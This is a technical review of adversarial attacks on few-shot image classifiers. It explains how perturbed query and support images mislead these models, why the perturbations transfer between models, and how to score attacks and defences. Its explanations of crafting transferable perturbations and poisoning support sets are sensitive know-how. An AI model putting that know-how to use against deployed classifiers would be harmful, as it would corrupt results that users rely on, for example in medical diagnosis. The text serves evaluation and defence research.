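# Transfer of adversarial perturbations between few-shot classifiers, and how to judge defences against them

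## How few-shot classifiers work and where they can be attacked

Few-shot classification sorts images into classes that each have only a handful of labelled examples. An ordinary image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from many labelled images and must be retrained to add another. A few-shot classifier works from a new list each time. The user supplies a few example images per class, and the classifier sorts further images among those classes straight away. This suits fields where labelled images are scarce or expensive. Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, mention diagnosing glaucoma and identifying skin diseases, where a confident wrong answer could do harm.

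Someone with access to a neural network that classifies images can compute a change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, that makes the network give the wrong answer. With a few-shot classifier, an attacker can make such a change either to the image to be classified or to the examples that define the classes.

### A task with five classes and five examples of each

Suppose a birdwatcher wants to sort photographs of herons, kingfishers, puffins, wrens and magpies, and none of these species appeared in the classifier's training data. She labels five photographs of each species, and these 25 images form the support set. Every further photograph is a query image, which the classifier must assign to one of the five species. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. This is a 5-way 5-shot task. A K-way N-shot task has K classes and N support images per class, though some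 papers use K for the number of images.

*Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the usual training method, which is designed to make training conditions match test conditions. In each round, the trainer draws a few classes at random from a large labelled collection, then a few support images and some separate query images from each class. The network classifies the query images using only that support set, and the trainer adjusts the network's weights to reduce the errors. There are 7,624,512 ways to choose five classes from 64 training classes, so memorising particular tasks does not help. The network lowers its error by learning to describe images in a way that makes members of the same class resemble each other, whatever the class. In the classifiers described below, the weights stay fixed after training, and the support set alone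 defines the classes of a new task.

### The prototypical network

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, proposed a very simple rule for using the support set. An encoder, the pretrained network *f*, turns each image into a feature vector, a list of numbers (1,600 of them in their experiments on small photographs). The classifier then averages the feature vectors of each class. If $S_k$ is the set of support images of class *k*, the class mean, or prototype, is

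$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|} \sum_{x \in S_k} f(x).$$

To classify a query image *q*, the classifier measures the squared Euclidean distance from $f(q)$ to every class mean, and the nearest mean wins. A softmax turns the distances into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid q) = \frac{\exp(-\lVert f(q) - c_k \rVert^2)}{\sum_{j} \exp(-\lVert f(q) - c_j \rVert^2)}.$$

If the squared distances to the five means are 1, 3, 4, 4 and 5, the nearest class gets a probability of about 80%.

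Expanding the square gives class *k* a score of $2c_k \cdot f(q) - \lVert c_k \rVert^2$, plus a term common to all classes. This score is linear in the feature vector, so the border between two classes is a flat surface halfway between their means. A support attack on a prototypical network exploits the fact that moving one class's mean also moves its borders with all the other classes.

### Classifiers that compare images differently

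*Learning to Compare* (Sung, Yang and colleagues, 2017) replaced the fixed distance with a learned one. Its RelationNet joins a class's feature map, which keeps the layout of the image, to the feature map of the query image. A second, smaller network then turns the pair into a similarity score between 0 and 1. When a class has several support images, RelationNet sums their feature maps, although *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021), which attacked RelationNet, describes an average.

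*Cross Attention Network for Few-shot Classification* (Hou, Chang and colleagues, 2019) keeps the class mean but adjusts it slightly for each query image. Its cross-attention network (CAN) computes which regions of the class and the query image match, gives those regions more weight, and compares the results by cosine distance.

*Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification* (Bateni, Goyal and colleagues, 2019) presents Simple CNAPS, in which the support set also adjusts the encoder. Its FiLM layers multiply each feature by one number and add another, and a separate network computes those numbers from the task's support images. Simple CNAPS then compares the query image with each class mean by Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely the features spread in each direction. Oldewage and colleagues, however, describe the version they attacked as using Euclidean distance.

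These differences affect how much a perturbed support image can change. In a prototypical network, it shifts the mean of its own class but leaves the feature vectors of all other images unchanged. In Simple CNAPS, it can also change the FiLM values, and therefore the features of every image in the task, including clean ones.

Tan and colleagues trained the first three of these classifiers for their attack experiments and measured clean accuracy over 2,000 random 5-way 5-shot tasks on two benchmarks, miniImageNet and CUB:

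| Classifier | Encoder | Image size (pixels) | miniImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical network | four convolutional blocks | 96 | 66.2% | 72.4% |
| RelationNet | ResNet-10 | 224 | 72.7% | 84.2% |
| CAN | ResNet-12 | 96 | 78.7% | 89.0% |

The classifiers differ in their encoders as well as their comparison rules, and one uses a different image size. If one classifier is easier to attack than another, the experiments cannot show which difference is responsible.

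Developers can now build a few-shot classifier without training an encoder. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) describes how a user takes a public encoder such as OpenAI's CLIP or Meta's DINOv2, computes feature vectors for a few support images, and puts a simple classifier on top. That classifier can be the prototype rule above or a linear classifier trained on those vectors.

### The benchmarks

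Vinyals and colleagues also made miniImageNet, a set of 60,000 colour images of 84 × 84 pixels, 600 in each of 100 classes. Most later work, including that of Snell and colleagues, uses 64 classes for training, 16 for validation and 20 for testing. CUB contains 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, so its classes look much more alike than those in miniImageNet. Tan and colleagues used 100 species for training, 50 for validation and 50 for testing.

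Triantafillou, Zhu and colleagues (2019) built *Meta-Dataset* because they thought miniImageNet was too narrow. The tasks in miniImageNet have a fixed number of classes and of examples per class, they test a classifier only on new classes from the dataset it trained on, and recent methods had reached similar scores on them. Meta-Dataset draws on ten datasets, including ImageNet photographs, handwritten characters, aircraft, fungi and traffic signs, and reserves two for testing. The number of classes varies from task to task, up to 50, the number of examples varies from class to class, and a support set can hold up to 500 images.

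The choice of benchmark affects how realistic an attack is, because support sets vary in size. In a 5-shot task, an attacker could plausibly supply all five examples of a class. Oldewage and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to be able to alter every image in a support set of 500, so on Meta-Dataset they perturb only a fraction of the support images.

### Adversarial perturbations and their budget

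An adversarial perturbation is a small change δ to an image *x*, computed so that the classifier misclassifies *x* + δ. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, list three common ways to measure the size of the change: the number of pixels changed, the Euclidean length of the change, and the largest change to any single pixel value. They add that none matches human perception perfectly.

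The perturbation budget ε caps how much each pixel value can change. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, and with ε = 12 a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 88 to 112. The budget doesn't limit how many values change, so an attack can alter all 21,168 values in an 84 × 84 colour image.

Papers state perturbation budgets on different pixel scales, so the budgets need converting before they can be compared. Tan and colleagues use 12/255, which is 12 on the 0 to 255 scale. Oldewage and colleagues rescale pixels to run from −1 to 1. In their appendix, they describe ε = 0.1 as a change of up to 10% of the full range, which is 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale, but their pseudocode, taken literally, allows only half that. Anyone repeating the experiments should check the code to see which limit was used.

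Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, so Carlini and Wagner round their perturbed images to valid values. They note that rounding slightly weakens the attack, which matters when testing images that will be shared as ordinary files.

### Projected gradient descent

Most of the experiments use projected gradient descent (PGD), which *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) established as a standard test of robustness. It requires a loss *L*, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. This is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. For a single image, PGD works as follows.

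1. Add random noise between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Run the classifier on the result and compute the loss.
3. Compute the gradient, which gives for each pixel value the direction of change that raises the loss.
4. Move every pixel value by a fixed step α in that direction.
5. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the range 0 to 255. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

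In symbols, with Π for the pulling back and *y* for the correct class,

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y))\big).$$

The attack uses only the sign of the gradient. Each pixel has its own cap, so when the loss is roughly linear, moving every pixel as far as allowed in the direction given by the sign raises the loss most. The tiny changes to thousands of pixels add up. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε from the original image.

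Mądry and colleagues tested the strength of PGD by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several small images of handwritten digits and objects. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. Their evidence comes from ordinary classifiers attacked one image at a time, and the conjecture may not hold for a support set whose images are perturbed jointly.

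An attack's success also depends on its settings. In one experiment, Oldewage and colleagues took 100 steps, each 3% of the budget. Tan and colleagues used a step of 0.05 with a largest budget of 12/255. If both figures are on the same 0 to 1 scale, the step is 12.75/255, which is more than the entire budget, so each step moves the pixels across much of their permitted range. Steps this large may well miss better perturbations. Tan and colleagues say they did not try to find the best settings, so their success rates are better read as what an attacker can achieve without much tuning than as a maximum.

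### The Carlini-Wagner objective

PGD fixes the budget and does as much damage as it can. The attack of Carlini and Wagner reverses this and looks for the smallest change that succeeds. Let $Z_i(x)$ be the classifier's raw score for class *i* before the softmax, and let *w* be the wrong class that the attacker wants. The attack minimises

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \neq w} Z_i(x+\delta) - Z_w(x+\delta),\; -\kappa\Big).$$

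The left-hand term keeps the perturbation small. The inner difference is the lead of the best rival class over *w*. If the rival scores 4.0 and *w* scores 3.2, the difference is 0.8, and the attack keeps trying to reduce it. Once *w* is ahead, the difference is negative, and the formula limits it to −κ, so extending the lead of *w* beyond κ brings no further benefit. At κ = 0 the image only has to cross the decision boundary, while a larger κ pushes it further into the wrong class. The constant *c* sets the balance between keeping the change small and making the attack succeed, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest value that still succeeds.

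Often the attacker does not care which wrong class wins. For that case *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), the guide to a software library of attacks and defences, gives an untargeted form, with *y* for the correct class:

$$\max\Big(Z_y(x') - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i(x') + \kappa,\; 0\Big).$$

This falls to zero when some other class leads the correct one by κ.

κ is measured in the units of the classifier's own scores, so the same κ can be hard to reach on one few-shot classifier and trivial on another. A prototypical network's raw scores are negative squared distances, whose size depends on the encoder. RelationNet's scores lie between 0 and 1, so a κ of 0.1 is a tenth of the whole scale. κ also cannot be converted into ε, because the Carlini-Wagner attack does not cap the change to a single pixel.

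### Attacking the question or the examples

In a query attack the attacker perturbs the image that the classifier is about to judge. Writing $h(S, q)$ for the classifier's prediction on query image *q* given support set *S*, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\delta} \; L\big(h(S,\, q + \delta),\, y\big).$$

The support set stays clean, so the attack affects only that one image. The classifier labels the birdwatcher's next photograph as usual unless someone perturbs that one too.

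In a support attack the perturbation goes into the examples, and the attacker maximises the loss over a whole collection *Q* of query images:

$$\max_{\delta} \; \sum_{(q,\,y) \in Q} L\big(h(S + \delta,\, q),\, y\big).$$

The attacker uses the images in *Q* only to develop the attack. The real targets are all the images that users will submit later, which the attacker does not alter. If the five kingfisher examples carry suitable perturbations, they still look like kingfishers and have the correct label, but their class mean is in the wrong place. The classifier then assigns clean photographs of kingfishers to other species for as long as that support set stays in use.

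The only change PGD needs to perturb support images is that the gradient must pass through the step in which the classifier learns from them. In a prototypical network, that step averages the embeddings of each class's support images. Tan and colleagues perturb all the support images of one attacked class. In each round they redraw the other classes, along with their support and query images, and the query images of the attacked class. They do this because an attacked class can appear with 3,876 different sets of four other classes from miniImageNet's 20 test classes, and a perturbation that works against only one of those sets would be of little use. Oldewage and colleagues aim to ruin predictions for all classes at once. They spread the perturbed images over every class, compute the perturbations against one fixed set of query images, and then test them on separate query images from the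 same task.

Tan and colleagues also ran a modified Carlini-Wagner attack on support sets. They replaced the original optimiser, Adam, with plain gradient descent because Adam had given them poor perturbations. Their paper uses *t* for both the attacked class and the label that the attack promotes, so coding the formula with the attacked class as *t* would produce perturbations that help the classifier recognise that class. The untargeted form above, with the attacked class as *y*, matches their stated goal.

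Some attacks perturb a support image to spoil a single prediction rather than a whole class. Wang and colleagues describe an attack by Shafahi and colleagues that alters a support image of one class until its feature vector nearly matches that of one chosen test image. The classifier then tends to put that test image in the wrong class. A test that measures accuracy over a whole class could miss this attack entirely.

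Query and support attacks also require different access. Anyone who can submit an image for classification can attempt a query attack, but must repeat it for every image. A support attack requires the attacker to influence the support examples. Wang and colleagues point out that users may simply download these from the Internet, so an attacker could publish perturbed images there. A contributor to a shared image collection, or an employee who assembles the examples, would have a more direct route. Once the perturbed images are in the support set, the attacker needs no further access. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the threat is smaller when the examples are few and come from a trusted source. The defender can also check a support set for tampering before anyone relies on it.

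### Surrogate and target models

PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack both need gradients, so the attacker computes the perturbation on a model whose weights they hold, called the surrogate, and then tries it on the target model. When the surrogate and the target are the same model, the attack is called white-box. Tan and colleagues assume a white-box attack throughout, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the support set. Oldewage and colleagues also test attacks on a different target model whose internal workings the attacker cannot inspect. These attacks succeed only if the perturbation transfers from the surrogate to the target, as perturbations of query images often do.

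Public encoders make it easier to build a surrogate model that resembles the target. An attacker who correctly guesses that a service runs on CLIP or DINOv2 can download the same encoder. The surrogate then differs from the target only in the small classifier on top and in any support images the attacker did not supply.

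## Deciding which kind of transfer to measure and how to score it

For ordinary image classifiers, transfer usually means that a perturbation computed on a surrogate also fools a different target model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) define it this way in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks. With a few-shot classifier, the classes, the support images and the query images can all change while the model stays the same. Papers on few-shot classifiers therefore use the word for at least four tests, and a perturbation can transfer under one test but not another.

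### Four tests with one name

Suppose an attacker perturbs the birdwatcher's five kingfisher photographs so that her classifier stops recognising kingfishers. She may later sort kingfishers alongside owls and gulls instead of herons and puffins. Tan and colleagues tested this case by putting the same perturbed support images into tasks where the other classes were newly drawn. In a separate test, they added the stored perturbation to new support images of the attacked class. This test is harder for the attack to pass because they had optimised the perturbation only for the original images.

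Oldewage and colleagues gave the same task and perturbed support images to a classifier with a different encoder. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generate Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Few-Shot Learning*, perturbed query images instead. They computed a single perturbation from a public encoder and added it to every query image in 2,000 later tasks unknown to the attacker.

| Test | What stays the same | What changes | Study |
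|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | Perturbed support images, attacked class, model | Other classes and their support images, all query images | Tan and colleagues |
| New support images | Perturbation, attacked class, model | Support images of the attacked class, other classes and their support images, all query images | Tan and colleagues |
| Another model | Perturbed support images, classes of the task | Model, query images | Oldewage and colleagues |
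| Unknown later tasks | Perturbation (on query images), encoder | All classes, support images and query images, and the classifier on top of the encoder | Hu and colleagues |

General terms for transfer don't fit few-shot tests well. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision systems, lists cross-model, cross-task and cross-dataset transfer. Its example of cross-task transfer is going from classification to object detection, a much bigger change than going from one 5-way task to another.

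Tan and colleagues' paper, the best-known study of detecting perturbed support sets, reports "transferability" results throughout but doesn't test transfer between models. All its attacks are white-box, as are those in an earlier version of the work, *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2020). Hu and colleagues' test doesn't measure transfer between encoders either, since the attacker and the victim use the same downloaded network.

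None of these groups tested a perturbed support set on a new task and a new model at the same time. Someone who posts perturbed kingfisher photographs online, without knowing who will use them, would need both kinds of transfer.

The right test depends on what the attacker controls. The test on new tasks suits attacks that use finished images posted online, and the tester should repeat it on other models if the attacker can't know the encoder. The test on new support images suits malicious software that adds a fixed pattern to whatever examples a user uploads. For this test, the tester has to choose which of the five stored perturbations to add to each new image and clip the results to the range 0 to 255, which can shrink the perturbation. The test on unknown later tasks suits an attacker who submits query images to a service built on a known encoder.

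Each of these tests needs query images that were not used to compute the perturbation. In a white-box attack on ImageNet tasks, Oldewage and colleagues cut accuracy from 52.2% to 1.5% on the query images they had used to compute the perturbation, but only to 14.8% on unseen ones.

### How different the other model is

How often perturbations transfer to another model depends heavily on what the two models share. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 detectors of faked face images, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training data. They tested perturbations from each detector on all the others. With AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks, sharing the exact architecture raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. With a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that also allows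 for small rotations and shifts of the image, sharing the pretraining raised it by 21 points and sharing the training data by 19.

The measured success rate also depends on how many surrogates are used and how their results are combined. Averaging over surrogates, Mamede and colleagues found a success rate of 7% for AutoAttack and 20% for the Carlini-Wagner version. When they took the most successful perturbation for each image, from either attack and any eligible surrogate, the rate rose to 64%. They had already excluded surrogates with the target's architecture or its complete set of manipulated training images. A real attacker couldn't pick the best perturbation without seeing the target's outputs, so 64% is an upper bound. But an average over surrogates, or a test with one surrogate, can make a vulnerable model look safe. Oldewage and colleagues tested only a few pairs of models, all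 variants of Simple CNAPS.

The attack method can matter as much as the models. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, a basic iterative attack much like PGD fooled its surrogate 99.6% of the time, but fooled a vision transformer, which has a very different design, only 7.5% of the time. A method designed to transfer better fooled the surrogate 97.5% of the time and the transformer 46.3% of the time. High success on the surrogate is therefore weak evidence of transfer, and a failure to transfer may be due to a poor choice of attack.

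### What an attack success rate counts

Tan and colleagues define ASR as the share of the attacked class's query images that the classifier puts in some other class, including images it would have misclassified without the attack. CAN has a clean accuracy of 78.7% on miniImageNet, so a perturbation that did nothing would still have an ASR of about 21%. This baseline is about 34% for the prototypical network on miniImageNet and 11% for CAN on CUB. An ASR of 40% would mean that accuracy had fallen by about 6 points for the prototypical network on miniImageNet, but by 29 points for CAN on CUB.

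These floors are approximate because the clean accuracies cover all the test classes, whereas Tan and colleagues attacked only 10 classes of miniImageNet and 25 of CUB. On CUB, the prototypical network's clean accuracy was 72.4% overall, but it was 84.3% when they used clean support images of the 25 attacked species as queries, with the other four images of the same species as support. The floor could therefore be 28% or 16%, so a tester should measure clean error on the attacked classes.

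The benchmark of Wang, Ge and colleagues counts every misclassified image as a success, which probably also explains some of its odd figures. Three related attacks scored 36.5%, 57.9% and 66.5% against an ordinary network, but 39.7%, 40.6% and 40.8% against a network trained to resist perturbations. Such training often lowers accuracy on clean images, and most of that 40% is probably error that was there before the attack.

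Other papers use different denominators. Mamede and colleagues divide by the number of images that the target classified correctly before the attack. *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) defines a transfer rate that divides by the number of images that fooled the surrogate. Suppose a target model correctly classifies 79 of 100 query images before an attack and 55 afterwards, and the 21 original errors all remain errors. Suppose also that 50 of the images fool the surrogate, and 30 of those also fool the target.

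| Images counted | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All query images | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Those the target got right before the attack | 24 of 79 | 30% |
| Those that fooled the surrogate | 30 of 50 | 60% |

Counting only the images the target classified correctly before the attack excludes errors it would have made anyway. To do this for a support attack, the tester runs each task twice on the same query images, once with the clean support set and once with the perturbed one. Counting only the images that fooled the surrogate can make a weak attack look strong. If only 10 images fooled the surrogate and 8 of them also fooled the target, the rate would be 80%, however many images were attacked.

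Another reference point is the error rate of random guessing, which is 1 − 1/K in a K-way task, or 80% for five classes and 98% for fifty. A classifier with an 80% error rate in a 5-way task is doing no better than guessing.

Hu and colleagues define ASR loosely, as the perturbation's success rate in fooling the classifier, and many of their 5-way results lie just under 80%. A classifier that put every perturbed image in the same class would be wrong 80% of the time, because a fifth of the images belong there. It would be hard to push the error much higher, since every image gets the same perturbation. A support attack on one class can reach 100% by moving the class mean so far away that the classifier never chooses that class.

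### Relative drop in accuracy

Oldewage and colleagues score attacks by the relative drop in accuracy, because the surrogate and the target can have quite different clean accuracies:

$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{attacked}}}{a_{\text{clean}}}.$$

In one test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, an attack perturbed half of the support images given to a target with a different encoder. The target's accuracy fell from 40.1% to 28.9%, a relative drop of 28% (11.2/40.1). Scoring the result by plain error rate would give an ASR of 71.1%, but the error rate was already 59.9% before the attack.

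Each accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2 percentage points. If the two errors are independent, the relative drop could be from about 22% to 34%.

Relative drop doesn't correct for chance. In a 5-way task, where guessing gives 20% accuracy, CAN would fall to chance after a relative drop of 75%, while a classifier with a clean accuracy of 40% would do so after a relative drop of 50%.

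The score also depends on which query images are averaged. Suppose an attack on a 5-way task makes one class unrecognisable and leaves the other four unaffected. Tan and colleagues measure ASR only on the attacked class, so they would report 100%. Oldewage and colleagues average over all the classes, so they would report a relative drop of only 20% if the five classes had equal clean accuracy. A reader can convert between the two scores only if the paper gives clean and attacked accuracy for both the attacked class and the others.

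### Perturbation budgets on one scale

| Study | Stated ε | ε on the 0 to 255 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | 3/255, 6/255, 12/255 | 3, 6, 12 |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 | 10 |
| Oldewage and colleagues | 0.05 | 6.4 or 12.8 |
| Oldewage and colleagues | 0.1 | 12.8 or 25.5 |
| Oldewage and colleagues | 0.3 | 38 or 77 |
| Oldewage and colleagues | 1.0 | 128 or 255 |
| Mamede and colleagues (ordinary classifiers) | 8/255 | 8 |
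| Wang, Ge and colleagues (ordinary classifiers) | 16/255 | 16 |

Oldewage and colleagues have two values because their pseudocode allows only half the change that their appendix describes. For ε = 0.3, the pseudocode gives a limit of 0.3/2 × 255, or about 38, and the appendix gives about 77. They describe ε = 0.3 as mostly imperceptible, which is more plausible for 38 than for 77. Even 38 is more than twice the 16 that Wang, Ge and colleagues call common practice.

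Because of this uncertainty, Oldewage and colleagues' budget at ε = 0.05 could match either the middle or the largest budget of Tan and colleagues, so we can't tell from the paper alone whose attack was stronger. At ε = 0.3, it is at least three times Tan and colleagues' largest, so a smaller budget can't explain why Oldewage and colleagues found weak transfer between models at that setting, while Tan and colleagues' perturbed support sets carried over well to new tasks. The two studies also differ in their classifiers, their datasets, the share of support images they perturbed and whether they attacked one class or all of them, so their figures don't show how much of the difference in transfer comes from changing the model.

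Attacks with equal budgets aren't necessarily equal either. RelationNet's 224 × 224 pixel images contain 5.4 times as many values as CAN's 96 × 96 pixel images, so at the same ε, the largest possible perturbation of a RelationNet image is 2.3 times as long in Euclidean distance.

Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend saving perturbed images as PNG or JPG files before testing them. Saving rounds each pixel value to a whole number, which can change it by up to half a unit, or a sixth of a perturbation budget of 3. PNG keeps the rounded values exactly, while JPG compression alters them again.

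### What a transfer result must state

- Which images carry the perturbation, how many there are, and which classes they belong to.
- What changed between computing the perturbation and testing it: the query images, the other classes, the support images, the encoder or the comparison rule.
- What the surrogate and target share, how many surrogates the tester tried, and whether the score is an average or the best result.
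- The attack method, the number of steps and the step size.
- ε on the 0 to 255 scale, the image size and the file format. For a Carlini-Wagner attack, give the measured Euclidean length and largest pixel change instead of ε.
- The number of classes and of support images per class, with the error rate of random guessing.
- Clean and attacked accuracy on the same query images, separately for the attacked class and the other classes.
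- The formula for any ASR, including which images it counts.
- The number of tasks and the confidence intervals.

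## Why perturbed query images work on other few-shot classifiers

A query image perturbed to attack a surrogate model often works against the target too, even though the attacker never sees the target's gradients. Researchers have offered two main explanations, both developed on ordinary classifiers. One concerns the directions in which the two models are sensitive, and the other concerns what both models have learned from their data. Few-shot classifiers are harder to attack this way because their classes change from task to task, but many of them share a public encoder, which makes the attack easier.

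### How much of the damage carries over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for the damage that a transferred perturbation does. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixels of a clean image, and $\hat g$ the same gradient on the surrogate. For a small perturbation δ, the target's loss rises by roughly $\delta \cdot g$. The attacker doesn't know $g$, so they choose δ to raise the surrogate's loss instead. If δ may have a Euclidean length of at most *r*, the best choice points straight along the surrogate's gradient:

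$$\delta = r\,\frac{\hat g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert}.$$

Putting this into $\delta \cdot g$ gives the loss added on the target:

$$\Delta L = r\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert} = r \cdot \cos\theta \cdot \lVert g \rVert,$$

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The cosine is called the gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In a white-box attack it is always 1, so the alignment is the fraction of the white-box damage that survives the move to another model. The size of the target's gradient matters too, because a target that reacts strongly to small changes is easier to attack from any surrogate.

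Suppose an image has only four pixel values. The surrogate's gradient is (0.4, −0.2, 0.1, 0.2), which has length 0.5, and the target's is (0.7, −0.1, −0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. Their dot product is 0.35, so the alignment is 0.35/0.5 = 0.7. With a perturbation of length *r* = 2, the target's loss rises by 2 × 0.7 × 1 = 1.4, compared with 2.0 in a white-box attack. If the target gave the correct class a probability of 80% before the attack, that probability falls to about 20%, compared with 11% in the white-box attack.

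The result changes with PGD, which uses only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. With ε = 1 the perturbation is (1, −1, 1, 1), which also has length 2. The target's loss now rises by 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is only 44% of the 1.8 that a white-box attack would achieve. The share is this low because PGD moves the third pixel by the full amount, even though the surrogate's loss barely depends on it, and that move lowers the target's loss. The cosine is therefore only a rough guide to how well PGD perturbations transfer.

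In real images, which have thousands of pixel values, even a low alignment can be enough for an attack to transfer. Two random directions in an 84 × 84 colour image typically have a cosine of about 0.007 in magnitude. An alignment of 0.1 is far higher and preserves a tenth of the white-box damage. If a white-box attack needs only a tenth of its budget to change the answer, an attack computed on a surrogate with an alignment of 0.1 can change it with the full budget.

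Demontis and colleagues tested the formula on small models, including one that told handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained the surrogates on different images from the targets and never queried the targets. When a surrogate and target had higher alignment, the transferred attack kept more of the white-box error. For each type of model, they also compared a strongly regularised version, which was smoother, with a weakly regularised one. The smoother versions were harder to attack and, on average, made better surrogates, even when trained on a fifth of the data. A complex model's loss has peaks that depend on its training images, and a perturbation that climbs one of these peaks may have no effect on another model.

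Their advice differs for attacks on training data, which are the most similar to support attacks. For those attacks, the best surrogates were generally the ones whose regularisation matched the target's.

A tester who holds both models can compute the alignment with only one gradient from each model per image, but an attacker can't compute it without the target's gradients.

### What different models have in common

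The formula doesn't explain why two separately trained models have aligned gradients. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that the alignment comes from the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does so after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to the image. Many useful features are not robust. For example, a faint texture might help identify a species in ordinary photographs, but a change too slight to see could erase it. Training favours any feature that predicts the label, so models trained on similar images learn similar non-robust features. A perturbation that reverses those features in one model therefore also reverses them in the others.

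To test this, they perturbed each training image until a standard classifier put it in a chosen wrong class, then relabelled the image with that class. They trained a new classifier on these images, whose labels all looked wrong to a person, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, it scored 63.3% when they picked the wrong classes at random. It scored 43.7% when each class always received the same wrong label, even though the visible content of the training images then pointed consistently to the wrong answer. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that help to classify real images.

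Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on images perturbed with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's perturbations fooled most often. This is what we would expect if the models relied on the same fragile features, although five architectures is a small sample. Shared features don't explain every perturbation, though. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built perturbations that don't use such features and don't transfer.

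*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) revises this account, arguing that the fragile features rely on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones. It uses this link to build perturbations that push other models towards a chosen wrong class.

### How much depends on the attack

Both explanations predate most of the attacks that researchers now use to test transfer. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues ran most attacks with the same surrogate (a ResNet-50), the same 1,000 images and ε = 16. The table gives the share of images that each model misclassified. ViT is a vision transformer.

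| Attack | Method | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One large step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 11.9% |
| I-FGSM | Ten small steps, much like PGD | 99.6% | 36.5% | 7.5% |
| MI-FGSM | Adds momentum, so each step also follows earlier gradients | 99.9% | 57.9% | 14.5% |
| MEF | Looks for a region where the loss is high all around | 99.3% | 95.3% | 68.4% |
| OPS | Uses gradients from many randomly transformed and perturbed copies | 99.8% | 98.8% | 90.6% |

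The ten-step attack succeeds more often than the one-step attack on the surrogate, but less often on both other models. With more steps, the attack fits the surrogate's peculiarities more closely. This agrees with what Demontis and colleagues found about unstable peaks, but their main remedy was to choose a smoother surrogate. The benchmark shows how much an attacker can gain without changing the surrogate. The two models' gradients at the clean image do not change from row to row, yet success on ViT ranges from 7.5% to 90.6%. Gradient alignment at the clean image is therefore a poor predictor of what a well-designed attack can do.

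Features that models share are not necessarily easy to attack. Across all 13 models and defences in the benchmark, the best attack aimed at a network's internal features averaged 71.6%, while another of the same kind averaged 36.8%, slightly less than momentum alone at 38.3%. Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that an attack has to find the features that matter to many models. They also found that several newer methods did worse than older ones, which they attribute to unfair comparisons in earlier papers.

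The benchmark includes no few-shot classifiers, but its results suggest that anyone testing query perturbations with PGD should add at least one attack that averages gradients over altered copies of the image.

### Why robust models make dangerous surrogates

Adversarial training, a common defence, trains a model on perturbed images so that it learns to resist them. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa reported in *Defense That Attacks* (December 2025) that models trained this way are also better surrogates. They built standard and adversarially trained versions of 36 architectures. For the main comparison, they used four small architectures as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in both versions. They perturbed 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ε = 16 and measured the targets' accuracy on them. Each figure below averages 32 pairs of models, and lower accuracy means stronger transfer.

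| Surrogate | Accuracy of standard targets | Accuracy of adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Switching from a standard to a robust surrogate lowered accuracy by 35 points on robust targets but only 6 points on standard ones. The robust targets scored roughly 59% to 69% on clean images, so a tester who attacked them only from standard surrogates would conclude that they held up fairly well.

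Awad and colleagues suggest that robust models rely on parts of an object that many other models also use. They mapped which pixels influenced the classification of an ostrich photograph, and found that the robust network relied on the head, body and legs, while the standard network relied on feather texture and background. A few such maps can't establish why perturbations transfer. Smoother loss functions, which Demontis and colleagues linked to better surrogates, could also contribute.

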